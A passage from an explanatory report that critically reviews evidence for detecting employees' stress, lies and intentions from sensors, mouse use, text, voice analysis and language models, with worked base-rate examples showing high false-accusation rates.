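For each participant, the researchers compared the predicted ranking of days, from least to most stressful, with the reported ranking. The best model's rank correlation averaged 0.19. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that model would put a day in the correct half of a person's days about 56% of the time. The most useful single feature was whether the person had gone to work that day, which an employer already knows.

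Garmin's wristband calculates its own stress score from heart rate. The average correlation between that score and what participants reported was 0.00. It was 0.01 for heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which many stress trackers use.

Booth and colleagues then showed that the same data can look impressive if each person's reports are split into "high" and "low" stress, as in many published studies. They trained a new model to tell the two apart, and its F1 score was 0.75, close to the 0.77 in an earlier study of stress in daily life. But the model's precision of 0.65, recall of 0.89 and accuracy of 0.62 imply that about 64% of the reports belonged to the category it was trying to detect. A program that put every report in that category would have scored about 0.78 without using any sensor data.

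Garmin's score may still reflect something real about the body. In a 2022 study, Das Swain and colleagues argued that a "semantic gap" separates what sensors record from what people report about their mental state. They found that psychological signals, such as the language people use, better predicted self-reported stress and anxiety, while behavioural signals, such as sleep, better predicted bodily arousal.

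A vendor can therefore raise its accuracy figure by choosing a reference standard that suits its sensors, such as bodily arousal for a wristband.

### Mouse and keyboard

*Stress Tracker* (2020) summarises several early laboratory studies that found signs of stress in how people used a computer mouse. Sun and colleagues linked stress to stiffer mouse movements, which they attributed to muscle tension, and Hernandez and colleagues found that stressed people touched more of the surface of a touch-sensitive mouse. If these results held in offices, employers could measure stress with equipment that many office workers already use.

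Freihaut and colleagues point out weaknesses in this literature. Sun's experiment had 49 participants, and their physiological arousal did not differ between the stressful and the relaxed condition. Another positive study had fewer than 20 participants. The largest earlier project, with 897 people in four experiments, found links between mouse use and emotion, but these links differed between experiments. In one experiment, for example, mouse use was related to positive but not negative emotions. Freihaut and Göritz had previously compared 24 mouse features in a laboratory experiment with 53 people and found no systematic effect of stress.

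Their next experiment was much larger, with 994 participants who worked at home with their own mice. Each person practised four mouse tasks: clicking on circles, dragging circles into a box, moving a slider and following a moving circle. The researchers then randomly assigned people to a stressful or an easy version of the experiment. In the stressful version, participants had to count squares among hundreds of distracting shapes before each mouse task, and they believed the tasks measured intelligence. The mouse tasks were identical in both versions.

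The team ran 59 comparisons of mouse features, and only one, the average angle of movement in the slider task, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, 12 were significant, while chance alone would produce about three. Most of the 12 concerned speed and acceleration, which overlap heavily, so stress may make people move the mouse slightly faster. The effect was far too small to be useful. The best of 24 attempts to identify which version a person had taken was right 59% of the time, and most were close to 50%.

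The experiment's main weakness is that the stressful version was not very stressful. Participants rated their stress at 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 4 in that version, compared with 0.89 in the easy version. A deadline or a hostile boss might affect mouse use more. The methods could detect patterns in mouse use, since they distinguished the clicking task from the dragging task with 100% accuracy.

A group at ETH Zurich then obtained more promising results under more realistic conditions. In *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection*, Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2023) observed 90 people in a simulated office, some of whom faced interruptions and a job interview while they worked. The best stress model reached an F1 score of 0.625, and mouse and keyboard data were more useful than heart rate variability. Researcher Jasmine Kerr says in ETH Zurich's *Detecting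 stress in the office from how people type and click* that the team wants to help workers, "not create a monitoring tool for companies".

The group's later field test was much less successful. In *One does not fit all*, Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2025) followed 36 office employees for eight weeks and compared their mouse, keyboard and heart data with the stress they reported during working hours. Predictions from a model trained only on other people's data had a rank correlation of 0.078 with an employee's reports. Adding information about how the features changed over time raised the correlation to 0.096.

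Models trained separately on each employee did better, averaging 0.188 for mouse and keyboard data. The average reached 0.296 when the researchers chose the best combination of model and features. This figure may be too high if they used the same results to choose the combination and to judge it.

Other field studies give some support to the idea that stress affects how people use a mouse. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (2021) found over seven weeks that stress was associated with a change in the balance between speed and accuracy. The paper warns that a difficult task could cause both the stress and the changed movements, in which case the mouse data might only reflect what the person was working on. In *Different Methods to Detect Stress in Knowledge Workers*, 38 experts let researchers record their computer use for five months. Among those with more psychological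 distress at the start, some measures of mouse use later decreased, but keyboard use showed no such change.

These studies used different tasks and features, so few are strict replications. But the effect shrank to almost nothing in the largest experiment, and in the ETH field test it was very weak for people whose data the model had not been trained on. An employer who buys a stress detector based on typing and clicking would be relying on the laboratory results that have held up worst.

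### New people and new years

A model that works for the people whose data trained it may fail on others, because habits differ so much. For example, one person might move the mouse quickly when stressed, and another after drinking coffee. A model could also lose accuracy when the company changes, such as after a reorganisation or a delivery of new laptops, even if the staff stayed the same.

*GLOBEM Dataset* (2022) combines phone and wristband data collected each year from 2018 to 2021 from 497 University of Washington students, some of whom took part in more than one year. Its accompanying benchmark trained 18 algorithms to detect depression in some groups or years and tested them on others. Neither the published methods for detecting depression nor general techniques for helping models work on new data performed well enough across datasets.

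This was a hard test, because the pandemic began in the middle of those four years and drastically changed students' movements. Depression in students is also different from stress in employees. But office work changed sharply in 2020 too, and a vendor that had trained its model on daily commuters would have had to start again when they began working from home.

More varied training data may improve predictions. In *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined data from a study of students and a study of patients with schizophrenia. Models trained on both were more likely to do better than simply predicting the average than models trained on only one.

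Another remedy is to train a separate model for each person, as in the ETH field test. *Personalized modeling of stress and blood pressure reactivity using mobile health data* (2026) compared personal models with a shared model, using data from Fitbit wristbands and blood-pressure readings. The personal models had an average probability of 0.849 of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen period of high stress than to another period, compared with 0.641 for the shared model and 0.5 for guessing.

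With a personal model, each employee has to report their stress for weeks before the software can learn to recognize it, and would have to do so again after a change of job or equipment. The software would also learn to reproduce any false answers.

### The same people in training and test data

Many other studies report high accuracy, in contrast to the weak results above. D'Mello and Booth cite surveys of wearable stress detection that report accuracies from 60% to 99%. *Machine learning-based detection of workplace stress using wearable and multimodal data* (2026) mentions several models above 90%, but warns of small samples and reliance on laboratory data. Data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data, partly explains the high figures.

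Suppose a researcher follows 20 workers for 50 days each. Ten are usually stressed and ten are usually calm, and each worker reports their usual state on 90% of days. Software records their resting heart rate and typing speed. In this example, neither measure is related to stress, but together they identify each worker almost uniquely.

The researcher pools all 1,000 days, trains a model on a random 800 and tests it on the other 200. Nearly every worker then has days in both sets. The model learns to associate a pulse of 58 and fast typing with "stressed", because both are typical of Ben, who is usually stressed. It then predicts "stressed" for Ben's days in the test set and is right 90% of the time.

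The model has learned to identify Ben rather than his stress level, so it would be right only about half the time for a new worker and could not detect changes in Ben's stress.

To avoid this, researchers can put all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set. Booth and colleagues did so, and they cite four other studies as examples of evaluations open to this bias. A personal model needs a different safeguard because it has to learn from the person it is tested on. Neighbouring hours resemble one another, so a random split would let the model infer the answer for 11 o'clock from the data for 10 and 12. The ETH group therefore kept blocks of time together when it tested its personal models.

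In *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices* (2018), Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues retested leading methods for predicting mental health, under conditions closer to real use. None came near its published performance, and they barely beat very simple rules. The high published scores had depended largely on how researchers set up the tests.

Besides leakage, studies can make the task easier by leaving out days of medium stress, which are the hardest to classify, or by evening out the numbers of stressed and calm days. Booth and colleagues criticise these practices too. D'Mello and Booth also object to discarding periods with poor sensor data, and they admit that some of their own earlier papers have such weaknesses.

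Reporting accuracy without a baseline can be just as misleading. *Mental health monitoring in the workplace using artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a study of 14 knowledge workers in which a stress model had an accuracy of 77%, a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.26. If the model chose between "stressed" and "not stressed", these figures imply that only about 18% of the reports were "stressed", so a program that always answered "not stressed" would have been right about 82% of the time.

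### Many features and few people

Sensor studies typically have hundreds of features and sometimes only a few dozen participants, so some features will correlate with the outcome by chance. Suppose a researcher measures 500 features in 20 workers, and none of the features are related to stress or to one another. With 20 people, a correlation stronger than about 0.44, positive or negative, is statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. About 25 of the 500 features will meet that standard, and the strongest will typically have a correlation of about 0.66.

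If the researcher reports only the strongest feature, readers will see a strong link between stress and, say, how long people hold down the space bar. That link will probably disappear when another 20 workers are tested. With 1,000 workers, the strongest of 500 useless features would typically have a correlation with stress of only about 0.10, so chance is much less likely to produce what looks like a strong link.

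Testing on held-back data doesn't help if the researcher has already used those data to choose the features, because the choice then depends partly on the test answers. This is another form of leakage. Robles-Granda and colleagues avoided it by ranking features separately for each round of testing, based on their correlations within that round's training data.

Researchers also make many choices that the number of features doesn't reflect. They can average mouse speed over a minute or a day, drop participants with odd data, call a stress rating of 3 "high" or "low", and try several algorithms. Freihaut and colleagues think this freedom, together with the number of small pilot studies that nobody followed up, makes unreliable findings more likely to be published. They published their own data and code, and as far as they know, none of the earlier mouse studies they reviewed had done so.

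IARPA's blinded tests guarded against both problems, because teams had to submit their predictions without seeing the answers of the people they were scored on. An employer could ask a vendor for the same kind of test, using a few hundred of the employer's own staff who volunteer to report their stress confidentially to an outside evaluator.

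## Experiments on detecting lies from words and voice

Deception research has a better reference standard than research on emotion or stress, because an experimenter who tells some participants to lie and others to tell the truth knows whether nearly every statement is a lie. But lies told on request may differ from the lies that employers worry about, and many studies fall short of this standard.

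### How researchers know who lied

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research on software that detects lies from text. Only 36 of the reports (12%) used statements that the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, researchers assigned people to lie or tell the truth but could not check what each person wrote. People who invent a story often borrow from real experiences, and honest people sometimes include false details, so the assignment doesn't guarantee that a statement is entirely false or entirely true.

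About 26% of the reports used indirect evidence, such as a court's decision or raters' opinions, to infer who was lying. Software trained on raters' opinions learns what people find suspicious, much as the emotion classifiers described earlier learn how people appear to others.

Assigned lies also leave out much of what makes lying at work difficult. Participants told to lie have not decided that the lie is worth the risk, and they lose little if it fails. An employee who falsely denies leaking a document chose to lie, has probably prepared for questions and could lose her job. She is also likely to hide one false claim in an otherwise true account, whereas 64% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed studied outright fabrication.

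Some researchers have studied lies that people told for their own reasons. One dataset contains interviews with students who all denied cheating in a trivia game, some of them falsely. Other researchers have used court hearings, where the stakes are high but nobody can be certain who lied.

Higher stakes might make lies easier to detect, because frightened liars could give themselves away. In UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke explains that her team's apparent evidence for this did not hold up when she tested it on new cases. The team had earlier found that a combination of signs, including facial movements, fewer words and more tentative language such as "maybe", distinguished deceptive appeals by people who turned out to be murderers from honest appeals with 90% accuracy.

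### People's accuracy and the cues available to them

Without special training or equipment, people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies because of truth bias, a tendency to believe what they heard. Police officers and other professionals do not detect lies significantly better than other people.

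People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people judging honesty strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), so they may disbelieve honest people who speak awkwardly. Another possibility is that there are few good signs to look for, in which case better training would not help much.

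Studies of language support the second explanation. *Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 studies in which software counted 79 possible cues to lying. Liars showed more signs of mental effort, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events and used fewer words for things seen, heard or felt. These differences make sense, since inventing a story takes effort and the liar has no real sensations to describe.

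The differences are also small. Researchers express them as g, the gap between the averages for liars and truth-tellers divided by the standard deviation. If there are equal numbers of lies and truths and the scores follow bell curves, the best accuracy from a single cue is

accuracy = Φ(g / 2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. Loconte and colleagues put the figure for cues that software counts from word lists at g = 0.26, which corresponds to an accuracy of 55.2%. Combining several cues can improve on this, but only if each adds information that the others lack.

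Even these small differences may be exaggerated. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) used simulations to show that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power could have greatly inflated many published effects. If a researcher compares 30 liars with 30 truth-tellers, the difference between the groups has to be about 0.52 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.2, every significant result in the expected direction will be at least two and a half times the true size, and a reader who sees only those results will expect an accuracy of 60% or more instead of 54%.

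Liars give fewer details on average. This is probably the best-documented cue, according to Levine, who is otherwise very critical of research on cues. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) told people to judge only how detailed a statement was, and their accuracy rose to between 59% and 79%. But an employee who explained a late expense claim in two lines may have been busy, and anyone who knows the rule can add details.

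### Voice stress and layered voice analysis

Companies have sold voice-based lie detectors for decades, mostly to police forces. Makers of voice stress analysis claim that the stress of lying changes tiny, involuntary tremors in the voice. The Israeli company Nemesysco sells a different technique, layered voice analysis, which supposedly picks up traces of brain activity in speech.

In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science* (2007), the phoneticians Eriksson and Lacerda examined the basis for these claims. Voice stress theory goes back to Lippold's 1971 research on small muscle tremors. According to a summary of the paper, that research covered muscles of the leg, arm and fingers and never mentioned psychological stress, and a 1981 study found no evidence of such tremors in the voice. For layered voice analysis, Eriksson and Lacerda relied on the public patent. Lacerda later wrote that they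 had found no evidence the method might work, and that it appeared to analyse the voice in a "crude and arbitrary" way.

A device could work even if its makers misunderstand why, so tests of its performance matter more than the theory. In one of the best tests, Damphousse and colleagues asked 319 recent arrestees in an Oklahoma jail about their drug use, ran the answers through a program of each type and compared the results with urine tests. Few deception studies include both lies that people chose to tell and an objective check. According to the US National Institute of Justice (2008), which funded the test, the programs caught an average of only 15% of the arrestees who lied and were no better than flipping a coin. At the time, one manufacturer claimed that more than 1,400 American law enforcement agencies used its product.

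The arrestees may have felt little stress, because a research interview about drugs is less threatening than a police interrogation, and vendors could reasonably call the test unfair for that reason. But many questions at work are no more threatening than that interview, and where the stakes are high, as in a theft investigation, honest employees are likely to feel stress too. Both types of program also did poorly in laboratory tests at the University of Florida, where neither detected lies better than chance (Hollien and Harnsberger, 2006, *Voice Stress Analyzer Instrumentation Evaluation*).

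Nemesysco responded to the Swedish critique with legal threats. It demanded that the British publisher, Equinox, withdraw the article, and Equinox left only the abstract online, The Local (2009) reported. In a note that replaced Eriksson and Lacerda's article, the publisher said that Nemesysco and its founder, Amir Liberman, considered the allegations highly defamatory and inaccurate, and objected that nobody had given them a chance to comment. The company also warned the two researchers that it might sue them for libel if they kept writing on the subject, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Lies, libel and layered voice analysis* (2009). Copies of the article then spread online.

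Physics Today's *Voice analyzer paper sparks lawsuit threat* (2009) covered the dispute and mentioned 25 local governments in the United Kingdom that were using the technology to look for fraud. Liberman told the magazine that the paper was more a personal attack than a scientific analysis. The paper's title is insulting, and a patent may not describe a product completely. However, the jail and laboratory tests examined working software, so their results don't depend on whether the critique was fair.

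### Training software on known lies

Analyzing text has detected lies better than analyzing voice stress. Loconte and colleagues combined results for 3,653 models from 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. That is well above the human average of 54% but close to the roughly 70% that trained people achieve when they score transcripts against detailed checklists. The researchers therefore suspect that accuracy from words alone cannot exceed 70% to 75%, whoever or whatever is judging.

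The 74.4% figure is probably too high for a new workplace. Developers had tested only 24% of the models in the wider review on independent data, and accuracy in such tests was up to 4.7 percentage points lower on average. Accuracy differed more between online and offline experiments. After adjusting for other differences, Loconte and colleagues estimated it at 80.5% for online experiments but only 62.0% for offline ones, such as those in laboratories. The offline estimate is uncertain (plausible range 45% to 76%), and the larger training sets available online may explain part of the gap.

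About a quarter of the reports have a further problem because they used the same popular collection of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, wrote the fake ones. Software can therefore score well by distinguishing travellers' writing from online workers' writing, even if it cannot detect lies.

Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can apply what it learns from one type of lie to another. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a small language model from Google, which means they continued its training on labelled examples. The examples came from three collections of true and false statements, one about opinions on topics such as abortion, one about past experiences and one about future plans. The table gives the results for the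 larger of the two versions they tested.

| Statements in the test | Accuracy after training on the same type | Accuracy after training only on the other two types |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 82.6% | 49.4% |
| Memories | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Plans | 71.5% | 55.7% |

The model did well on familiar types of statement but was close to chance on the others. One reason is that signs of lying can reverse between topics. People who described real memories or plans used more concrete words than those who made them up. With opinions, the liars used more concrete words, perhaps because it is hard to argue abstractly for a view one doesn't hold. A model that has learned from memories to treat less concrete language as a sign of lying will therefore tend to classify sincere opinions as lies.

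Training on all three types together solved much of the problem, with an accuracy of 79.3% on a mixture of them. A vendor could in principle do the same for the workplace, but it would need many verified lies and truths for each kind of statement, such as explanations of absences, answers in exit interviews and denials of misconduct. Few employers have these, and staff who agreed to write them for research would again be telling lies they had been assigned.

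### Asking a language model for a verdict

Managers are more likely to paste a statement into a chatbot than to train a model. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that early chatbots judged between 67% and 99% of messages true, depending on the prompt, compared with 59% to 64% for people.

Later tests showed that a model can also err in the opposite direction. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, on people talking about their feelings towards friends, and judged 71.7% of those statements true. In interviews about cheating, however, it called more than three-quarters of the interviewees liars. Telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person,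 such as an FBI agent, made little difference.

*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies, the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. A vendor could advertise that the model catches 85.8% of liars, but a program that called everyone a liar would catch 100%. The model's accuracy would be about 53% with equal numbers of lies and truths, and about 26% if only one person in ten lied. Similarly, in the experiments, accuracy on one set of interviews fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. People had been right more than 70% of the time on those interviews.

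Models that reason step by step before answering may do better. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 of the hotel reviews described above, with three prompts. With its best prompt, OpenAI's o3 recognised 75% of the fake reviews and 74% of the genuine ones, about as well as models trained for the task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not reason in this way, judged 91% of the reviews genuine on average, but DeepSeek's R1, which does, still judged 79% genuine. The o3 result is impressive, but different groups of people wrote the fake and genuine reviews, so it is hard to know how much of o3's success came from detecting lies.

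The wording of the prompt changed the verdicts but did not necessarily make them more accurate. With a neutral prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judged 79.5% of the reviews genuine, and 62.5% of its verdicts were correct. When the prompt added that half the reviews were fake, the model judged 55.5% genuine, which is closer to the true share. But its accuracy also fell to 55.5%, and a smaller share of the reviews it called fake were actually fake.

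Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether expert knowledge would help models detect lies. They gave four models 700 statements from five collections, including the hotel reviews, court transcripts and cheating interviews. Each prompt described one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the trials the software also supplied relevant passages from the theory's main publications. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average. The passages made no difference to accuracy.

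The choice of theory also made little difference to accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but it greatly changed how many statements the models classified as true. Models prompted with the theory that liars avoid details others could check classified only 32% of statements as true. Those prompted with Levine's own theory, that most people are honest and listeners believe them by default, classified 88% as true. A company that writes the instructions for such a tool could therefore largely determine how many employees are accused of lying, without making the accusations more accurate.

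The four models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which are fairly recent but weaker than the best models of late 2026. Claude was the most accurate of the four, so stronger models may do better. Giving a model labelled examples can also help. Markowitz and Levine cite an experiment by Miah and colleagues in which language models reached nearly 80% on the court transcripts, although those transcripts' labels depend on how the trials ended. The 2026 meta-analysis can't establish whether stronger models do better, because its searches ended in March 2025 and only 12 of the reports it analysed statistically had tested large language models.

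None of these figures applies to a model that checks a statement against evidence. If an employee says she was in Leeds on Tuesday and the company's door records place her in London, a model with access to both can point out the conflict. According to Levine's theory, evidence and confessions are the best ways to detect lies. Experiments on isolated statements exclude both. Checking records is a more promising use of language models, but an error in the records or a colleague borrowing her pass could produce the same conflict, so somebody would still have to ask her about it.

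### Screening a thousand statements

The lie detector in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, was more accurate than the average model that Loconte and colleagues reviewed. Suppose a company instead uses software with a sensitivity and a specificity of 75%, roughly the average accuracy in the meta-analysis and the best result for o3. The company screens 1,000 routine statements, such as explanations for absences, and 2% of them are again lies.

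- Of the 20 lies, the software flags 15 and misses 5.
- Of the 980 true statements, it clears 735 and wrongly flags 245.
- It flags 260 statements in total, of which 15 are lies.

The positive predictive value is 15 / 260, or about 6%, so roughly 16 of every 17 flagged employees told the truth. A flagged statement is still almost three times as likely to be a lie as an average one, which might justify checking a receipt but not accusing anyone.

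The same software would be much more useful where lies are common.

| Share of statements that are lies | Flagged lies per 1,000 statements | Flagged truths per 1,000 statements | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 245 | 6% |
| 10% | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| 30% | 225 | 175 | 56% |
| 50% | 375 | 125 | 75% |

Most experiments correspond to the last row, but routine screening is probably closer to the first. Screening for something rarer still, such as theft of company secrets, would produce an even larger share of false alarms. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at every base rate, which may not hold if the rarer lies are of a different kind.

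Developers could make the software more cautious, but for half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 2%, it could wrongly flag only 15 of the 980 true statements while still catching 15 lies. Its specificity would have to rise from 75% to about 98.5% without losing sensitivity.

Running a second test on the 260 flagged statements would still leave most of the flags wrong. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were entirely independent of the first test's, it would flag about 11 of the 15 lies and 61 of the 245 true statements, so about 16% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two tests that analyse the same words will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if an employee's vague style misled one language model, it may well mislead another.

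As in the earlier example, a program that labelled every statement truthful would be right more often than the software. Loconte and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in published research. When 90% of the statements in a dataset belonged to one category, the average model was right 83.6% of the time, while a program that always chose that category would have been right 90% of the time.

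### How a verdict changes accusations

The harm from false flags depends on how people act on them. Most people hesitate to call someone a liar, partly because they may be wrong and have to answer for it. Software may make them less hesitant because they could blame it for the mistake.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested this with 1,536 true and false statements about people's plans for the weekend. They trained a classifier that was right about 67% of the time. It recognised 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths, so it leaned towards accusation. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement. These judges knew that half of the statements were lies, earned a bonus for a correct answer and knew that an accusation could cost the writer money.

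| What the judges could see | Share who accused the writer | Share who judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 19.2% | 46.5% |
| The software's verdict, whether they wanted it or not | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| The verdict if they asked and paid a small fee | 31.8% | 50.8% |

Access to the software raised accusations by more than half. Only 31% of the judges who could ask for a verdict did so. Among those who asked and were told "lie", 84.9% accused the writer, compared with 40.2% of judges who received the same verdict without asking.

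People who ask for a lie detector may be somewhat more suspicious than others, but not nearly enough to explain the 84.9%. Von Schenk and colleagues let another group ask for a verdict and then told them it was unavailable. Those who had asked accused the writer 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had not. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

If managers made accusations from the 260 flags in the screening example at the same rate as judges who paid for a "lie" verdict, they would make about 221 accusations, of which 208 would be false. At the lower rate for judges who had not asked for a verdict, they would still make about 98 false accusations. Managers might well be more careful with colleagues than the judges were with strangers, especially if they knew that lies were rare. But an employer who has paid for a lie detector is more like the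 judges who asked for a verdict than those who did not.

Employers often promise that a person will review the software's output. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines were true. They were shown verdicts from a fictitious model that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They relied more on the more accurate model, but departed more from its verdicts the more confident those verdicts were, especially when the verdict was "lie". Human involvement either reduced accuracy or made no difference. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a model alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

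In such experiments, where about half of the statements are lies, a reviewer who dismisses accusations makes many mistakes. In the screening example, a reviewer who dismissed all 260 flags without reading them would be right about 245 of them. A useful reviewer would have to find the other 15, which people are unlikely to do from the same words alone. They would need other evidence, such as a receipt, a door record or a witness.

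## Predicting what employees will do next

An employee's intent is a plan they haven't yet carried out, such as resigning, copying a customer list or organising a union. The only check on a prediction of intent is what the employee later does, and even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the employee already had the plan at the time.

### Plans, risk groups and changes in behaviour

A label such as "likely to leave" can mean three different things, and products often blur them.

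| What the label could mean | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee has a plan | She has decided to resign in March | Her own account, or an accepted job offer |
| The employee belongs to a group with a raised risk | Staff in their first two years resign more often | Resignation records of many similar employees |
| The employee's behaviour has changed | She writes to fewer colleagues than she did in spring | A comparison with her own earlier messages |

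People intend to do something only if they plan to do it, so predicting an action is different from detecting an intention. An insurer can predict that young drivers will have more accidents without assuming that any of them plans to crash. Similarly, a model that uses only age, pay and length of service might predict resignations fairly well while containing no information about anyone's plans. A change in an employee's behaviour is more specific to that person, but it could come from a new project, an illness or a divorce rather than a plan to leave.

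Employees' later actions are an imperfect check on what they had planned, because some people who mean to resign never do, and others leave suddenly when a recruiter calls. An employer estimating how many people to hire next year can mostly ignore this problem, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to confront an employee about her supposed disloyalty.

### Emails and leaving a company

Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues compared employees' language with personnel records of who later left in *Enculturation Trajectories* (2018). They analysed 10.24 million internal emails that 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology company exchanged between 2009 and 2014. Their main analysis of departures covered 68 people the company asked to leave and 56 who resigned.

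The researchers measured how closely each person's style of writing matched that of the colleagues they exchanged emails with, and called this cultural fit. For each month, software sorted the words that a person sent and received into 64 LIWC categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words. If O is the share of each category in the sent emails, I is its share in the received emails and M is the average of the two, then

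fit = −log [ ½ Σ O log₂(O/M) + ½ Σ I log₂(I/M) ]

The expression in brackets is 0 if the two styles are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, so a higher fit means a closer match. This method uses LIWC's word lists to compare styles, not to infer emotions, so LIWC's poor record at tracking feelings doesn't count against it.

Low fit was a strong predictor of dismissal. In the researchers' model, the company dismisses 46% of employees with low fit (the 5th percentile) within three years, about four times the share for employees with median fit. Newcomers whose initial fit was one standard deviation higher had a 42% lower risk of dismissal. Their risk of resigning was 32% lower, but with only 56 resignations this difference could be due to chance.

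The opposite result would be more useful to an employer trying to detect intent, because dismissal is the company's decision. A measure that predicts dismissal may reflect how managers and colleagues see an employee more than what the employee plans to do.

Employees who eventually resigned at first adapted to their colleagues' style just as those who stayed did, but their fit peaked about halfway through their time at the company and then declined. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the decline as a weakening attachment to the company, though they acknowledge that they could observe only behaviour, not the thinking behind it.

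A manager would find this pattern hard to use because the researchers plotted it knowing when each person had left. They rescaled everyone's time at the company to run from 0 at hiring to 1 at departure. The peak typically came about halfway through, which would be around month 6 for someone who left after 12 months and month 15 for someone who left after 30. A manager looking at an employee's tenth month doesn't know the departure date and can't easily tell the start of a long decline from a bad few weeks. When the researchers repeated the analysis in ordinary months, they found a similar rise and fall among people who resigned, but the estimates became less certain over time as people left.

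The study compares the average path of people who resigned with that of people who stayed, but a manager needs to know how many employees with falling fit go on to resign. Only 56 of 8,238 monthly observations were resignations, or about 0.7% a month, so if even a few per cent of the people who stayed had temporary declines, they would outnumber those about to leave. A direct test, preferably at a different company, would fix the model in advance, flag people using only the emails available at the time, and count resignations over the next six months.

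### Invented employees

Few researchers have access to a company's complete email archive. *How to make them stay? (2023)* explains that privacy policies often keep detailed resignation records out of reach, so researchers commonly use employees' stated intention to leave instead. Stated intention is better evidence of a plan to leave than age or pay, but it doesn't show who will actually leave.

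Like many others, that paper uses a public IBM dataset of 1,470 records of fictional employees, which include education, job satisfaction, income and whether the employee left. *Designing for Ethical AI (2026)* quotes a description of it as "a fictional dataset created by IBM", and *Retention Is All You Need (2023)* calls it a widely used synthetic dataset.

Some researchers nonetheless draw conclusions about real people from this dataset. Yang and Islam (2020), in *IBM Employee Attrition Analysis*, looked for the main reasons employees resign and concluded that monthly income, age and the number of previous employers have a significant effect. *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition? (2024)* describes each row as "a unique employee" and the dataset as a valuable foundation for predicting who will leave.

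If the person who generated such a dataset made low-paid employees leave twice as often as the rest, any competent algorithm would find that low pay predicts leaving, but that result would not show whether the same is true of real employees. Researchers can use invented data to check that a program runs and to compare how well algorithms find planted patterns, but an accuracy of 90% on invented employees is not evidence of any particular accuracy on real ones.

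Research on insider threats (employees who misuse their access to steal data or cause damage) has the same problem. Its standard test dataset, CERT from Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a large organisation's computer logs and adds a few scripted offenders. Glasser and Lindauer describe in *Bridging the Gap* (2013) how they helped create such data for a US military research programme. In one scenario, an employee angered by layoffs uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain. The simulation links job satisfaction to punctuality, so the employee starts to arrive late. A detector that treats lateness as a warning sign would do well on this scenario because the designers wrote that link into the program.

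Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real logs, so their choices of parameters for the synthetic data were "largely ad hoc". They explain that the data can be used to test whether a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, but not whether such employees are more likely to be malicious. At best, the data can confirm that a detector finds threats that fit the designers' own ideas of malicious and normal behaviour. They also warn that their method of generating emails is unsuitable for testing sentiment analysis, so a high score on such data can't support a vendor's claim that its product finds disgruntled employees from the tone of their messages.

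A later Carnegie Mellon project, which Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, inserted fictional offences into records of real computer use. This is an improvement because researchers can measure false alarms more realistically when a detector has to handle real people's irregular habits. But the offences are still invented, so researchers can't use the data to measure how many real offenders a detector would catch.

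### Language models and insider threats

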